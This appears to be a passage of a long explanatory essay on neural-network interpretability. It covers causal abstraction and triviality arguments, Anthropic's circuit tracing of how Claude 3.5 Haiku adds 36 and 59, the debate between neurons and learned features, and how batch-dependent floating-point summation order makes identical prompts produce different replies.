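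Some matches failed, however. One algorithm carries the first input forward and does everything else at the end. No rule scored much above 50 per cent for it on new examples, even though the theorem implies that a perfect rule exists. The non-linear rule could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but it never got above 55 per cent on a training set of 1.28 million. The rule was probably too small to hold the enormous lookup table that the proof describes. In practice, researchers cannot yet match every algorithm to every network.

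Still, the perfect scores show that when the rule is flexible, high interchange-intervention accuracy is weak evidence that a model performs the algorithm. An untrained model does not check who gave the mango to whom, so the trained rule must have done that check using the model's activity as input.

### Rocks and rival algorithms

Philosophers had already raised this problem for computers in general. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 gave arguments, now called triviality arguments, against the view that a physical system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states in the right order. Suppose a program goes through states 1, 2, 1 and 3, and a rock warms up over a morning. We can label the rock's physical states at nine, ten, eleven and noon "1", "2", "1" and "3". The rock has then gone through the program's states in order, so on this view it has run the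 program.

A natural reply to the rock argument is that the labels cover only what the rock did, whereas a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. David Chalmers therefore required a system to have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program. Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise, so the new theorem is more troubling than the rock argument. Geiger and colleagues, who proposed causal abstraction as a condition for running a computation, accept that the theorem amounts to an even stronger triviality argument.

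The theorem is also an extreme case of what statisticians call non-identifiability, where the evidence fits more than one account. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of a network's activity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one rule can match an algorithm to a network.

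Some of these alternatives cause no problem. The thirteen-number network also fits an algorithm that checks the first pair and then does the rest in one step. That algorithm only leaves out B2, so both descriptions can be true. The three-gate circuit and the shortcut circuit do conflict, because only one of them checks the second pair separately. But the rule that connects them is reversible, so each counts as an abstraction of the other. We can't use interventions to decide between them unless we restrict which interventions count.

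Someone who favours the physical explanation can reasonably object that a record of voltages is the same for every observer and has no competing descriptions of this kind.

### Restricting the rule

Allowing only linear rules blocks the general theorem, and the Pythia results give some support for this restriction. They also suggest an easy control: fitting the same kind of rule to an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence of what the model has learned. The eight-layer rule fails this test, while the linear rule does much better.

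Linear rules can also mislead, though. In some of the Pythia tests they scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that they too had learned part of it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear rules combine causally unconnected features so that together they behave like the variable the researchers are looking for. This is more likely with more expressive rules. In one test, a rule made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The model may still have a real feature for number that the rule missed.

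Too strict a limit can make a rule miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of their activity and its position in the size of that activity. Linear rules cannot separate the two. At the time of writing, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model in which a causal variable had turned out to need a non-linear rule, but it would be risky to assume that none exists. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the problem of choosing a rule powerful enough to find the variables a network uses without also finding spurious ones, and they know of no principled way to make that choice.

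Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activity. Some proposed testing how much a probe could memorise, or preferring probes with shorter descriptions. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled the dispute. It may help to ask how much work an account saves, which is a version of the standard that Gross and colleagues used for compact proofs. A rule that looks up the answer for every text saves none, so this test excludes the rule in the proof. Deciding which less extreme rules to exclude still takes judgement.

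*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards. Each high-level variable should have its own set of low-level parts, with no overlap. Researchers should penalise a rule that assumes away a real causal influence. They should also change several variables at once, because testing them one at a time can miss how they interact. According to the paper, a complicated enough rule could still pass.

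### Predicting what comes next

Geiger and colleagues are less troubled by the theorem than the researchers who proved it. Even a strange rule gives an experimenter a way to control the network, for example by making it behave as if two matching shapes were different. On the what-if account, this kind of control is much of what a causal explanation should provide. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

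Usually, though, we want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we should conclude that the procedure is less general than we thought. A rule that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to give predictions like this.

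There is some evidence that this approach works. A 2025 study by Huang and others found that locating causal variables with linear rules helped predict how a language model would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira for the first time. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained the non-linear rule on stories with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on stories with different names.

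This is a better reply than a fixed limit on complexity, because it gives a reason for preferring some rules to others. But the test has to be demanding, because the same non-linear rules had scored 100 per cent on new stories that used familiar names. Ordinary held-out examples would not have exposed the problem. How far the new inputs should differ from the old ones depends on what someone wants to predict. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't settle this, just as proportionality alone could not settle which variables belong in an explanation.

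Prediction may also fail to distinguish two algorithms that give the same answers on every input. The three-gate circuit and the shortcut circuit give the same answers for all sixteen combinations of 0s and 1s. We could tell them apart by damaging or retraining them, because breaking one part of the three-gate circuit would spoil only the second check. If damage and retraining affected both circuits in the same way, it would be hard to say what the dispute was about.

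### One gate, two operations

A trace seems to avoid all this because it describes what the machine did without proposing an algorithm. Whether it succeeds depends on what the trace records. Consider a logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. Engineers often let high stand for 1 and low for 0, but they could equally do the opposite:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
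|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

This is an AND gate under the usual labelling, since its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Reversing the labels leaves the voltages unchanged but makes it an OR gate, whose output is 1 if at least one input is. No measurement of the gate by itself could show which operation it "really" performs.

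AND is also multiplication for single bits, since 1 × 1 = 1 and every other product is 0, but OR is not. So even the claim that a chip multiplies depends on a labelling. The claim that it adds is less sensitive, because a one-bit adder is still an adder if we swap the labels on every wire, but the numbers it adds change. If an eight-bit adder computes 3 + 5 = 8 under one labelling, with nothing carried in, then under the other it computes 252 + 250 + 1 = 503, where the extra 1 is the carry. A trace of the numbers would be different, although every voltage is the same.

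A trace of voltages needs no such labelling. Recording one involves choices, such as where and how often to measure, but these affect how detailed the record is and don't assign a meaning to it. A trace of numbers does need a labelling, so it depends on a mapping, as does the algorithm-level account that defenders of such traces criticise.

The two mappings are still very different in practice. The labelling of voltages is short, the chip's designers chose it in advance, and it stays the same for every program and input. Nobody has to train it on a million interventions to make it match the arithmetic. It also lets us predict what the chip will do with numbers it has never processed. These are good reasons to trust a trace of numbers, but Geiger and colleagues give the same reasons for trusting some algorithm-level accounts over others. Someone who accepts these reasons for the arithmetic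 can't reject every account of a model's features merely because it uses a mapping.

Someone who wants to avoid any mapping has to describe everything as voltages, including the output. Asking why a model wrote "Paris" already relies on two mappings, one from voltages to bits and one from bits to tokens.

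## How a large language model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good subject for comparing a higher-level account with a trace, because everyone agrees on the right answer and researchers can try every problem of a given kind. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds two numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and the main findings, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares them with the model's own description of how it adds. The model gave the right answer to all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers looked most closely at one, which they wrote as "calc: 36+59=".

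### A rough size and a last digit

The network works on the sum along several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. A feature for numbers that end in 9 feeds into one for adding a 6 and a 9 in the last place, which feeds into one for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. There is also a path of medium precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

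The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network like this needs such entries. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, g(a) + h(b), and the feature is active when that input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. We can regroup the four contributions:

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

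Both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one on the right must too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the network must first compute something narrower.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They also traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. The network does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying. They think the mismatch arose because the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its answers.

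### A second network that imitates the first

A trace of this run would include the activity of every neuron. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers in a layer, like max(0, x1 − x2) in the thirteen-number network. The researchers did not start from neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Instead they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's blocks of neurons using many more units, only a few of them active at a time. These units are the features in this account, and ideally each one stands for a single property of the text. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them, and about 235 are active on an average token. Training minimised the total of two quantities:

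error in imitating the neurons' output + penalty for active features

Even after training, the imitation had an error of about 22 per cent by the researchers' measure. For each prompt, the researchers add error terms, which are the numbers needed to restore the model's real values. They also copy the model's attention pattern, which determines how much information moves between tokens. The corrected imitation gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The outputs would match even if the features were badly chosen, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

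The researchers next build a graph of how the features influence one another. The influence of feature s on feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight that connects them, and the influences on t add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the features that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

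For addition, the researchers could check their labels unusually well by plotting each feature's activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums. A feature for sums of about a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one for particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. They had made many errors when they relied on examples of ordinary text. For example, they mistook the 6-and-9 feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Most subjects can't be plotted on such a grid, so the labels in other graphs are probably less reliable.

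### Changing the features

Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers tested it on the model itself. They set a group of features to the negative of its normal value and observed the effects later in the computation. Doing this to the features for the final 6 of 36 disrupted the last-digit path, left the estimate of the size mostly intact, and made the model answer 98. The 8 is the last digit we would expect from adding 9 to itself. But when they did the same to the final 9 of 59, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

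Both answers are consistent with carrying, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 carry a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. The path that estimates the sum's size provides better evidence against carrying. In the school method, the tens depend on the last column, so disrupting that column should also disturb the estimate, but it mostly did not.

The strongest support comes from texts that don't look like sums. The 6-and-9 feature was also active just before the year in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Geiger and his co-authors wanted a causal account to succeed on unfamiliar inputs in this way, and a label that merely fitted the original sums would probably not have done so.

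The interventions are a weaker test of the graph than they seem, though. The method almost guarantees that changing a feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next one, so only the later effects and the final answer really test the graph. The researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push features below zero to change an answer, and they suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

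### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is error terms, which affect other parts of the graph but which nobody can interpret or trace to a source. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malicious code. The part of the graph for the scrambled words was nearly all error terms, so the researchers could not find out what led to the refusal.

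Copying the attention pattern also leaves unexplained why the model draws on particular words. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It does not show the more interesting fact that the model drew on that word because "Aunt" came before it. The graph for 36 + 59 likewise does not explain how information about both numbers reaches the equals sign.

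The imitation may also work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many methods, including some closely related to this one, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The 1998 result makes it unlikely that the explanation of the 6-and-9 feature is misleading in this way, but it is little evidence about the features nobody tested.

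### Three questions for the account and the trace

Suppose we also had a complete trace of the run that produced 95. In its last step, the network gives every possible answer a score by multiplying its final activity values, h_i, by a set of weights. The gap between two answers is therefore

score(95) − score(85) = Σ h_i × (W_i,95 − W_i,85)

The trace contains every term in this sum, so it gives exact answers to "why 95 rather than 85?" and "why 95 rather than 96?" But each answer is a list of thousands of small contributions, and neither list shows that the first contrast depends on size and the second on the last digit. To find that out, we would have to follow the contributions back through billions of operations and know what to look for.

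Both 85 and 95 end in 5, so the last-digit path cannot distinguish them, but the size estimate can. Some direct evidence supports this. When the researchers reversed the 6-and-9 features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, so the other paths seem precise enough to exclude 85. They are not precise enough to exclude 96, but the last-digit path excludes it because it does not end in 5.

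The trace of 36 + 59 doesn't contain the model's answer to 36 + 58, but anyone with the weights can get it by running the model again. That takes a fraction of a second and is more reliable than any theory of how the model works. The account predicts 94, because 6 and 8 give a last digit of 4 and the size of the sum hardly changes. But anyone who assumes the model adds correctly would also predict 94, without knowing about the paths, so a correct prediction would be little evidence for the account. The account also predicts, more specifically, that the last-digit features will change while many of the size features stay the same. That prediction depends on more than the graph of a single sum. It also uses the plots and connections that the researchers worked out for all 10,000 sums.

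| Question | Trace of 36 + 59 | Account of the two paths |
|---|---|---|
| Why 95 rather than 85? | The exact gap in score, in thousands of terms | The estimate of the size |
| Why 95 rather than 96? | The exact gap in score, in thousands of terms | The last digit |
| What would it answer to 36 + 58? | No answer without another run | 94, using a different last-digit feature |
| What if we disrupted the 6 in 36? | No answer without another run | Roughly the right size with a wrong last digit, but not which digit |

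The account takes much more work to produce. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. A trained person then needs one or two hours to understand a typical graph, and longer to test it. The same transcoder can be reused for every prompt that people study, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software available for popular open models. But the work would not be worthwhile for a single sum. The account is also less precise, since nobody could use it to calculate how much higher 95 scored than 96.

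### Trigonometry and rules of thumb

Two other groups have described addition in other language models, in terms that sound quite different. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, as in the small networks that learned modular addition. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the models also represent the number's overall size. Each circle scores a possible answer c with the same kind of cosine as in those small networks:

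cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

Here T is the period. If the four circles counted equally, three possible answers to 36 + 59 would score as follows:

| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Only the largest circle separates 95 from 85, and the three small ones account for nearly all of the separation between 95 and 96. This division is almost the same as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

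Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and found that many followed simple rules, such as responding when one of the numbers, or the result, falls in a certain range or has a certain last digit. No single rule gives the answer, but together they favour the right one. They called this a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in the features they studied, along with the addition-table entries and the connections between them. They suggested "graph of heuristics" as a better name.

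They regard the trigonometric account as complementary to theirs, because it starts from how a model represents numbers, while theirs starts from the steps of the computation. This is mostly convincing. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, and its activity is also a wave of period 10, so both descriptions can be true. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves described neurons by adding waves and applying a threshold.

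The accounts conflict if someone offers either as a complete explanation. Some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that start with 9, or with 95, and Ameisen and colleagues say that waves cannot describe these. They also accept that some of their less important features may be by-products of the circles. Claude 3.5 Haiku may add differently from the models that the other two groups studied. But those two groups both analysed the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain why their accounts differ. Researchers could test how much each account explains by removing the circles and the rules of thumb in turn from one of these models and checking which errors follow. They don't have proofs that would settle the question, although they did for the much smaller networks that learned group operations.

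### Neurons instead of features

Nikankin's group found its rules without training a second network, which suggests that the features may not have been necessary. Ameisen and colleagues had found that their features did substantially better than neurons. But in that comparison they simplified the neurons by ignoring weak activity, and they did not run the same tracing method on all of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with learned features more fairly, using an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the activity of the neurons themselves, whereas earlier researchers had measured the output of the whole block, and they used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence. On a test of whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, about 200 neurons reproduced its behaviour almost perfectly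 when every other neuron was held at its average value, and it took about as many learned features to do the same.

Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among the features of a different model, including groups for Texas and for saying "Austin". Adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. This approach has no error terms, because the neurons are part of the model itself. However, the researchers say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

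Interest in neurons grew in the autumn of 2026. That October, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to gradual growth in what a neuron detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls these ideas a working hypothesis and says the 90 per cent figure depends on how much weak activity we count and what we treat as one job.

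Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested these ideas in a related model. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in the model's specialised blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also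 found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron is still only a small part of an explanation.

There is evidence on the other side. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Within a model family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that combinations of neurons gave better explanations than single neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012. That result may have little bearing on current language models, because Cammarata found that later design changes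 made neurons much easier to interpret.

Neurons now look like at least a serious alternative to learned features, and they take less work to use because nobody has to train a transcoder. This does not discredit the account of 36 + 59. Finding similar rules with both kinds of unit is a reason to trust those rules more, since they are less likely to be artifacts of the transcoder.

### Whether neurons are closer to the hardware

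An account based on neurons is closer to a trace of the arithmetic than one based on learned features. The trace includes each neuron's activity, because the computer calculates it during the forward pass, but not the activity of learned features, which a different network calculates. The choice of neurons is also not entirely arbitrary. The model applies a simple function to each neuron separately, so a description that used rotated combinations of neurons would no longer describe the calculation as the model carries it out. Anyone who wants an explanation in terms of parts that are the same for every observer therefore has a good reason to prefer neurons.

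Features are no closer to the transistors than neurons are. In the 6502, a transistor is a physical part with a fixed position, but a neuron in a language model has no transistor of its own. The kernel assigns the neuron's calculation to whichever processing units are available, and those units calculate other neurons a moment later. The researcher Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and treats both neurons and features as variables, the named quantities that a program works with. Replacing neurons with features therefore keeps the explanation at the level of the program.

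The labels also need as much justification with the trace as without it. The trace records a neuron's value, but not the fact that the neuron responds to sums ending in 5. Once researchers have established that fact, the explanation applies to any chip on which the same weights produce the same numbers.

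## The same prompt and weights giving different answers

The same weights and prompt can produce different numbers, even on the same chip. A language model can give two different replies to the same prompt even when the software always picks the most likely token. The model's mathematics can't explain this, because the weights and the prompt define one exact set of scores. The difference comes from how the computer carries out the sums, so in this case the execution does explain what the model does.

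### Why the order of a sum matters

Suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits and rounds after every addition. To add 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The other two 4s vanish in the same way, and the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair comes to 1000 and the second to 8. Adding those gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. (The exact sum is 1012.)

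Chips round binary numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The next number after 1 that it can hold is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 is added to the first small number and then to the second, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, gives the same total in both orders.

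### From a busy server to a different word

A server that runs a model for many people collects waiting requests into a batch and puts them through the network together. The batch size therefore depends on how many other people are using the model at the time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the batch size affects how a kernel divides its work. With many requests, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums. With only a few, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. In the three-digit example, the two methods give 1000 and 1010.

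These small differences pass through the layers and slightly change the score of every possible token. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because one is well ahead. But Yuan's group shows two runs that had produced the same text up to a point where the leading candidates for the next token were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Each run took its most likely token. A language model takes the tokens it has already written as input, so the two runs had different inputs from then on.

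The order of the sums changes because the server is also handling other people's requests, which vary and which no single user can see. Many people first thought that a chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order and that the sums follow whichever finishes first. That explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. Yuan and colleagues wrote something similar, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes the passage to dispute it. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. A typical forward pass contains no operation that depends on which core finishes first, so if the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would send exactly the same replies.

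### Eighty replies to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so most versions first differed from one another after that point.

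The company then replaced the kernels with "batch-invariant" ones, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. Because the model and the prompt stayed the same, this is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition had caused the replies to differ.

Fixing the order makes the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant ones. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that output fell by 56 per cent when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. The overhead seems to be shrinking, though. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead.

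Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four models on five sets of maths and programming problems, always taking the most likely token. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated everything in BF16, in FP32 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant digits. The largest change in accuracy was in a model with 7 billion weights that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers:

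| Format | Spread in accuracy, AIME 2024 | Spread in reply length, AIME 2024 | MATH500 problems with differing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 99.6% |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 86.0% |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |

AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems. The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, although the paper's summary describes them as if they were the largest differences. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 scores means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart, or at least six of the 30 problems. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, even though the model gave more than one reply to nearly every problem. A model of similar size that does not write long chains of reasoning varied by 1.7 points and about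 210 tokens on AIME.

### What the order explains and what the model explains

Suppose somebody asks the same question about Feynman on two days and gets "New York City" the first day and "Queens, New York" the second. The weights can't explain the change, because they were the same on both days. The order of the additions was different, and the experiment with the batch-invariant kernels shows that this is why the answer changed.

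The order does not explain why two answers were so close that rounding could change which one the model gave. Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true, and the model's training text presumably contains plenty of each. To explain the near-tie, we have to look at the model and its training. The same kernels also rounded differently during the previous 102 tokens without changing any of them.

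Later experiments support dividing the explanation this way. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared replies from five models with and without other requests in the batch. Before two replies first differed, only 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of tokens changed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports 62 changes in 32,640 predictions from a smaller model, all among the 1,405 predictions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

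The reason one prompt gives two replies and another gives only one seems to be mainly in the model, not in the size of the rounding errors. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran 100 maths problems in both BF16 and FP16. They changed the number format instead of the batch size, but the effect on the scores is similar in kind. The replies differed for 59 problems. Late in the network, the difference between the two runs was no larger for those problems than for the other 41 (1.02 against 1.14 on their measure). The gap between the top two scores, however, averaged 0.04 where the replies split and 5.73 where they did not. We would expect a small gap at the point of a split, so the finding about the errors is more informative.

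Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also changed the model instead of the kernels, training it to widen the gap between the scores of its first and second choices. On maths questions, the share of replies that changed with the batch size fell to 38.1 per cent, from 53.8 per cent for a model that had ordinary training on the same material. The rounding errors were as large as before, which shows that the gap itself affects whether a reply changes. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent, so this is not an attractive fix.

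Researchers disagree about how the rounding errors reach the final scores. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) attributes the problem to the early layers, where small errors grow rapidly. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured almost no error growth from one layer to the next in three models. Chu's group compared the stored activity for earlier tokens with that of a reference run and found that the difference stays small until the first token changes, then jumps, by a factor of 41 in one model. Correcting about one or two tokens per reply was enough to make whole replies identical again. These findings fit Khatri's result better, and they mean that nearly all of a reply's trace is irrelevant to why the reply changed.

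### The level where the answer lies

A single trace would not have answered the question about Feynman, because it records only one order of additions. Traces of both runs would show many numbers that differ in their last digits, and we would still have to know that the important ones are the two scores at the 103rd token.

The traces also don't need to go down to the transistors. A record of the voltages would contain the order of the additions, but any voltages that gave the same sums, rounded in the same way, would have led to the same word. Batch-invariant kernels can still give different answers on different chip designs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gets results identical to the last bit across designs by allowing only multiplications and additions that follow a common standard for rounding. The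 chips remain physically different, so the differences that changed the answers must have been in the arithmetic.

A higher-level explanation does not work well here either. "The server was busier" is shorter than a list of additions, and the load does affect their order, but knowing the load would be little help in predicting what happens next time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different reply, starting at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found similarly uneven results. For texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed more than half of the predictions and a batch of 32 disturbed none, while for texts of 512 tokens no batch size they tried had any effect. Explaining these patterns requires knowing how the kernels group the additions for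 each size.

The arithmetic level therefore explains why the same prompt and weights give different answers better than the levels directly above and below it do. Defenders of the trace can fairly count this in their favour, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that the voltages are the real explanation.

### Whether it is only noise

Someone who prefers higher-level explanations can reply that none of this is part of the model's behaviour. On this view, the model stores where Feynman was born and rounding sometimes changes the wording of its answer, so an account of the model can ignore rounding, just as an account of a person's opinions can ignore a slip of the tongue.

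The reply works in many cases. Both answers about Feynman are correct. When Du's group gave a model 164 programming problems in the two formats, the texts were identical for only 26.2 per cent of the problems, but for 97.6 per cent the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed. Khatri trained probes to detect properties such as the sentiment of a sentence from a model's internal activity. Changing the batch size in BF16 altered 0.14 per cent of the probes' classifications of the prompt, compared with 2.1 per cent of the model's first tokens. The model's representation of its input is evidently more stable than its choice of words.

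It works less well when a later step depends on an early token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes the current year before naming the British head of state. If it writes 2021, the answer should be Elizabeth II, and if it writes 2024, Charles III. According to the paper, most changes to a single token are likely to be superficial, but if the model gave those two years nearly equal probabilities, the order in which the computer added some numbers would determine which monarch the model named.

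Maths problems have many steps of this kind. On another set of 100, Du and colleagues found that the number format decided whether one model got 19 of the problems right. The model solved 9 of these only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so its totals were almost the same, at 27 and 28. A more accurate model, which got about two-thirds of the problems right, changed on only 2 per cent. Programs that write software over many steps vary as well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that one model solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of a set of programming tasks in ten runs with the random draw off. Rounding may not be the only cause, since the software tools these programs use can also behave differently from run to run.

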